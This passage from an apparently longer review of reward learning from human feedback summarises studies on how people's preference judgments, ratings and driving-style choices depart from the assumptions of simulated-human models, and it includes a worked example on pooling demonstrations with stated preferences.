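In all four experiments that tested both models, the control group's answers matched the regret model more often than the partial-return model. The groups steered towards partial return moved significantly towards it every time. The groups steered towards regret did so only with the display and with training in the same game, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret.

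The experiment that displayed the numbers shows that people can be influenced, but displaying them isn't a practical method because calculating them requires the true reward. The groups also saw different pairs, which may explain some of the increase. One clip ended early in 21% of the control group's pairs, compared with 46% and 41% in the other groups.

Participants learned to calculate the total or the regret and practised with feedback. The researchers then asked them which path had the highest "score so far" or "biggest possible final score", so the experiment mainly tests whether people can follow a rule. The researchers replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group, 9 of 19 in the partial-return group and 1 of 11 in the regret group for failing the attention and comprehension checks. These uneven rates make the groups harder to compare.

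Getting people's preferences to match a model more closely also didn't guarantee a better learned reward. Training people to follow partial return led to poor learned rewards, at least partly because few pairs contained a clip that ended early. Performance improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 such pairs with synthetic labels.

Participants trained in the delivery game and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards. The regret group found it harder to concentrate than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point difficulty scale) and felt less able to work out the quantity they had learned (4.6 against 6.0). The researchers suspect that fatigue cancelled the effect of the training. Both groups' answers still led to near-optimal rewards more often than the control group's.

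**Wording.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes" moved people towards partial return. Asking which "reflects better decision-making" made no significant difference. The paper's summary table marks this second wording as increasing agreement with regret, but the detailed figures show a fall of 1.2 points. The researchers excluded 33 of 60 people from this experiment. In the version with uncertain outcomes, they used "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage judgments by change in expected return, but answers shifted significantly towards regret.

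### Correcting errors or asking something else

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods leave a person's reward function unchanged and affect only how the person turns it into answers. They also considered whether participants had simply learned the assigned reward better. If so, they argue, one group's answers should have fit both the regret and partial return models best, which did not happen. But the answers of people trained to follow regret also fit the partial return model slightly better than the control group's did, so better understanding of the reward may explain some of the effect.

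The interventions don't necessarily correct mistakes. Someone can count the coins correctly and still prefer the van heading for its destination, and asking about immediate outcomes makes them answer a different question. Participants trained in the same game agreed less with the partial-return rule than with the regret rule, with average ratings of 4.2 and 6.3 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

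When the learner assumes that people judge behaviour by partial return, their answers to a narrower question about immediate outcomes can be more useful to it than answers they fully agree with. But when people answer by their own preferences and there is no known reward to check against, this question could lead them to leave out something they care about, such as where the robot is heading.

Random noise would make answers less consistent under every wording, so it can't reproduce a shift towards one particular model. A simulated human could instead use a different rule for each question, adding up rewards for "immediate outcomes" and mixing in regret for "Which do you prefer?". This would also allow a test of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' proposal to collect and combine both kinds of answer. Answers based on summed rewards show that winning the lottery is better than losing, while answers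 based on regret show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. Each answer would then need a label showing the learner which question it belongs to, much as feedback needs to be labelled as a rating or a demonstration.

### Partial credit for failures

Ratings leave people even more freedom, because they have to decide what each number means. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The player has to find a set of three cards among 12 that are all the same or all different in each of four features (number, shape, colour and fill).

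All participants scored the same 34 choices by the robot. They knew the correct solution and had the same goal, but were not told how to score the choices. Correct sets received an average score of 9.9. Failures averaged 4.2, and their scores varied widely.

A failure can be close to correct in two ways. The robot may have picked two of the three right cards, or its cards may satisfy the rule for three of the four features. These can conflict: in one of the paper's examples, two cards are right but only one feature satisfies the rule. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's scores:

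score = constant + a · (right cards) + b · (features that satisfy the rule)

For nine people, only the number of right cards had a significant effect; for seven, only the number of features did; and for 20, both did. On average, the formulas explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores.

The researchers then used each person's formula to score choices on 10 million simulated boards and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. They reduced the boards to eight cards, which leaves 56 possible choices, so a random guess would be right 1.8% of the time. On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the correct set 62.9% of the time on average, and individual networks ranged from 3.2% to 100%. People who knew more about machine learning or had played Set before did not have significantly more effective formulas.

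Random noise cannot explain this range, because the formulas produced scores with no random errors. Formulas that give credit for right cards, satisfied rules or both all give their highest score to the correct set, so the networks differed in how easily they could learn from the partial credit. The participants' actual scores might have produced a different range, because the formulas smooth out any inconsistency, but 34 scores per person were too few to train a network.

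Simulated ratings built from binned returns, like those of Metz and colleagues, would not capture these differences. If only a correct set earns reward, every failure falls into the same bin. To include partial credit, researchers could give each simulated human its own values of a and b, drawn from formulas fitted to real people, and add random noise. In a robot task, the two quantities might be how close the arm came to its target and how many of the instructions it followed. Using one average formula for everyone would leave out the variation that made some networks fail.

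### Preferring one of several best paths

People may prefer one way of doing a task over another even when both earn exactly the same reward. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) asked 10 graduate students to give positive or negative feedback to an agent crossing two small grids, each with two equally good routes to the goal. In one grid the routes looked identical, and no participant preferred either. In the other, one route ran past pits, and six of the 10 said they preferred the safer route, mostly because the agent was less likely to fall in. The other four had no preference. Participants stated these preferences in interviews after the task, and the paper does not report whether their feedback matched them.

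A simulated human that makes random errors would criticise both routes about equally often, so it would not reproduce a preference for the safer one. A reward learner trained on feedback that consistently favours the safer route could learn to assign low reward to the squares near pits themselves. The preference may not be a mistake, though, because the routes are equally good only for an agent that never takes a wrong step, and an agent that is still learning takes many.

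Sahni and colleagues built several simulated teachers to find out how such preferences affect learning. Some praised every optimal action, while others praised only one of the routes. The agent combined this feedback with rewards from the environment and did not learn a reward function. In the grid with pits, it learned fastest from the teachers that favoured the safe route. It also learned faster from a teacher that favoured the risky route than from one that praised both. Its average reward remained significantly below optimal until episode 109 with the risky-route teacher and until episode 177 with the teacher that praised both. The researchers' explanation is that the agent explores less when only one route is praised. In a larger version of the other grid, with wider corridors and many optimal routes, the agent learned most slowly from a teacher that praised only one path.

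Researchers could model this preference by having some simulated teachers praise only the safe route and the rest praise both. They could also calculate the value of each action for an agent that occasionally slips. The route past the pits would then score lower without a separate rule about danger.

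## Drivers who want a car that drives differently from them

A learner that combines demonstrations with answers assumes that both reflect the same reward. Driving is a good place to test this assumption because people can both show how they drive and judge how a car drives them. If someone wants to be driven differently from how they drive, their demonstrations will differ systematically from what they want as a passenger, however skilfully they drive.

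### Driving and being driven

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile track of expressway and city streets. In a later session they rode as passengers while the car repeated parts of the route in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. Nobody told them that one of the styles was theirs. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own driving from quirks such as braking too early, so the researchers adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and smoothed out sideways wobble.

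The researchers gave each style a defensiveness score, an average of measures such as distance to the car in front, braking distance and speed in turns. Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). This p-value is probably too small, because the test treats about 60 choices by 15 people as independent. Six of the 15 never preferred a different style to their own. The difference was significant in only two of the four driving tasks. In a task that involved passing a slowing car, participants on average chose a more aggressive style than their own.

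Participants were poor at recognising their own driving style. In each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which one that was. One participant complained that a car left more room than they would have, although it was repeating their own driving. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. But people rated preference and similarity for the same rides, so they may instead have assumed that a ride they enjoyed resembled their own driving.

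The simulator did not move, which can make people drive faster than they would on a road. Part of the gap could therefore come from the equipment, much as clumsy keyboard steering spoiled demonstrations in the DemPref study. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a full car cabin on a moving platform. The researchers secretly recorded 32 people steering along a copy of a real country road while the simulator controlled the speed. As passengers, the participants rated the comfort of a passive style at 8.40 out of 10 on average, the replay of their own steering at 7.06 and a sporty style at 5.80. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own steering.

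However, the replay included people's small steering errors, and half of the participants had never driven in a simulator before. A program steered the passive car, so some of the preference may have been for smoothness rather than caution.

Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, avoided this problem by using the same controllers for every style. Their neural network learned each person's speed, following distance and lane changes on a simulated highway. Twenty-four people then rode with a copy of their own style and with more cautious and more aggressive versions of it. More than 25% preferred the cautious version and more than 20% the aggressive one. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version as more competent and trustworthy than the copy. The gap between how people drive and how they want their car to drive therefore varies in direction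 as well as size, and making every car slightly more cautious than its owner would be wrong for at least a fifth of these participants.

### When people choose the settings

In the studies discussed so far, participants could only choose among a few ready-made styles. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove manually and then adjusted an automated car on a touchscreen until they found it comfortable. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept closer to the centre of the lane and left more time behind the car ahead. An automated controller may steer more smoothly than a person at any setting, so the speed and following distance are better evidence of what people wanted.

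In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) had 28 participants drive in a simulator and then set the time they wanted the car to stay behind the one in front. They generally chose a longer time than they had left when driving themselves, although this depended on their driving style.

The strongest evidence against a gap between how people drive and how they want an automated car to drive comes from an experiment on a real motorway. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) had 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drive normally for half of a route and then drive the other half the way they would want an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), the averages were 0.38 and 0.36, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.272). But participants drove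 manually in both halves, and Basu and colleagues had warned that people might not be able to demonstrate the style they want. The participants may therefore have wanted their own style, or they may have been unable to show a different one.

The same participants then rode in a defensive car and rated its comfort from −3 to 3. Those who drove much like the car rated it 2.26 on average, and those who drove more aggressively rated it 1.83. This suggests that people prefer a familiar style, but the two groups are different people, and aggressive drivers may give lower ratings to any automated car. Haselberger and colleagues found that people who scored high on angry driving gave lower comfort ratings whatever the style. When Vasile and colleagues asked participants which styles they would want in an automated car, 26 of the 42 included the defensive one they had just experienced.

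Other results fall in between. *Should my vehicle drive as I do?* found that many of its 35 drivers liked their own style, but not all did, and not in every situation. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, by Peng, Wei and colleagues, found that its 24 participants were more comfortable when the car's speed, lane position and turning were closer to their own. A driver can want a car to be a little more cautious than they are and still dislike one that drives very differently.

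Despite this evidence, some developers aim to copy the driver. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume in *STAGE* that people expect a car's style to closely resemble their own habits. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) criticises earlier work for scoring personalised cars by how well they imitate manual driving, without asking drivers whether they are satisfied. It proposes a system that learns from the driver's interventions while the car is driving itself. Because drivers make these corrections while being driven, the corrections may reflect what they want as passengers better than demonstrations do.

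### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A car has to learn how far to stay behind the vehicle in front at 100 km/h. Its owner says that 40 m (about 1.4 seconds) is right but drives at 28 m (about 1 second). The car has 10 demonstrations, which average 28 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, and 20 stated answers, which average 40 m with a standard deviation of 20 m.

Averaging reduces noise. The variance (the squared standard deviation) is 10²/10 = 10 for the average demonstration and 20²/20 = 20 for the average answer. A learner that assumes a single target weights each average by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

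estimate = (28/10 + 40/20) / (1/10 + 1/20) = 32 m

The demonstrations get two-thirds of the weight because their average is less noisy.

Suppose the owner wants 40 m. The answers alone give a typical (root-mean-square) error of √20 = 4.5 m. If the demonstrations were also centred on 40 m, pooling would reduce this to √(1/0.15) = 2.6 m. But they are centred on 28 m, so the pooled estimate is 8 m too short on average. Its typical error is √(8² + 6.7) = 8.4 m, nearly double the error from the answers alone.

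The break-even gap is √(10 + 20), or about 5.5 m. The reduction in noise from pooling outweighs the harm only when the gap is smaller than this. The threshold falls as data accumulate. With 100 demonstrations and 200 answers, a gap of 1.7 m would cancel the benefit of pooling.

Collecting only more demonstrations makes the estimate worse. Another 90 would move it to about 28.6 m, while the learner's expected error, which is based on the noise alone, would fall from 2.6 m to 1.0 m even though the actual error would grow. Measuring the noise more carefully wouldn't help either, because the learner would give even more weight to demonstrations from someone who always drives at almost exactly 28 m.

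A simulated human whose only errors are random noise can't reveal this problem, because its demonstrations and answers are both centered on 40 m. Pooling them then always lowers the expected error, provided the learner has the correct noise level for each source. If the standard deviation of the demonstrations rose from 10 m to 30 m, pooling would still give a typical error of 4.0 m, compared with 4.5 m for the answers alone. Researchers could try every noise level and conclude each time that more types of feedback are better.

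A study with an assigned reward could also miss the difference between how people drive and how they want a car to drive, because participants who are told to keep a distance of 40 m will try to do so, whatever distance they keep in their own cars.

### Which target is right?

The learner could notice that the two sources disagree. If they shared a target, averages at least 12 m apart would occur only about 3% of the time. But the data don't show which source to believe, and the best choice depends on what the owner really wants:

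| Distance the owner really wants | Typical error, answers only | Typical error, driving only | Typical error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m, as stated | 4.5 m | 12.4 m | 8.4 m |
| 28 m, as driven | 12.8 m | 3.2 m | 4.8 m |
| 34 m, halfway between | 7.5 m | 6.8 m | 3.3 m |

If the driving reflects the real preference, the answers are misleading, and pooling the two again does worse than using the driving alone. Pooling does best in the last row because the two errors partly cancel.

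There are good reasons to doubt the stated answer. The owner may say 40 m because it sounds responsible, and Haselberger and colleagues note that social desirability can bias self-reports. The owner may also believe that they already drive at 40 m, as the participants who misidentified their own style might have. After a week in a car that keeps 40 m, they may be annoyed by other drivers moving into the gap and realize that they had kept to 28 m to prevent this.

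The way someone drives may also be an unreliable guide to how they want the car to drive. Traffic or a hurry may push them closer to the next car than they would like. Even a freely chosen gap of 28 m may feel right only while they control the brake, so the same person may sincerely want 28 m as a driver and 40 m as a passenger.

The hidden replays used by Basu and Haselberger and their colleagues provide a better test than either source alone. In this example, the owner would ride at several distances without being told what they were, then choose the ride they would want every day. On average, the results of those two studies are evidence against copying a person's driving, but they don't confirm that stated answers are correct, because participants judged rides and did not name a distance in advance. Schrum and colleagues' results suggest that the preferred distance would also differ from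 person to person. The choice affects other road users too, and Vasile and colleagues ask how an automated car could suit an aggressive driver and still obey traffic rules.

### A simulated human with two targets

To simulate the car's owner, a program would need a separate target for each feedback type. It could draw the distance the person wants as a passenger, then draw a gap and subtract it from that distance to get the one they aim for when driving. Answers would scatter around the first distance and demonstrations around the second. For a reward with many features, the program would need two lists of weights, and might give speed more weight when demonstrating than when comparing. Merker and colleagues' simulated demonstrator, which can ignore a feature completely, is a special case.

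Researchers would also have to decide which target to score the learned reward against. As the table shows, this choice can change which kind of feedback looks best, so it would be safer to report the results for both targets.

A learner could use the same idea to correct the demonstrations. Suppose the gap averages 12 m across many people, with a standard deviation of 5 m. The learner would add 12 m to the demonstrated distance and 5² = 25 to its variance. If the owner wants 40 m as a passenger, pooling the corrected demonstrations with the answers would give a typical error of 3.6 m, compared with 4.5 m from the answers alone. Even unlimited demonstrations would only reduce the error to 3.3 m, because the learner can't tell from them how far this owner's gap is from the average.

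To set the average gap and its spread, researchers would need the same people to both drive and ride, several times each, at the same speeds and in the same traffic. Repetition would let them separate real differences between people from noise. In the example, noise alone would give the measured gaps a standard deviation of 5.5 m. If the measured standard deviation were 7.4 m, the real spread would be √(7.4² − 5.5²), or about 5 m. Shah et al. and Saljoqi et al. each measured manual driving and chosen settings in the same people, so their data would be a good place to start.

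A single distribution would not suit all conditions, though. In a dissertation on following distances, Siebert found that the time people want to leave behind the car in front doesn't depend on speed when they drive themselves, but gets shorter at higher speeds when the car is fully automated. The difference between the two preferences therefore changes with speed. Siebert and Wallis (2019) found that passengers in automated cars want a longer following time when fog or a truck blocks their view.

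The gap may also shrink as people get used to automated cars. *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021) describes a survey of 352 people about their own driving and what they expect from a self-driving car. According to Insurance Journal (2021), most wanted a car that drives like them but less aggressively, while those who trusted the technology expected it to behave much like them. A measurement from someone's first automated ride could therefore overstate the gap a year later.
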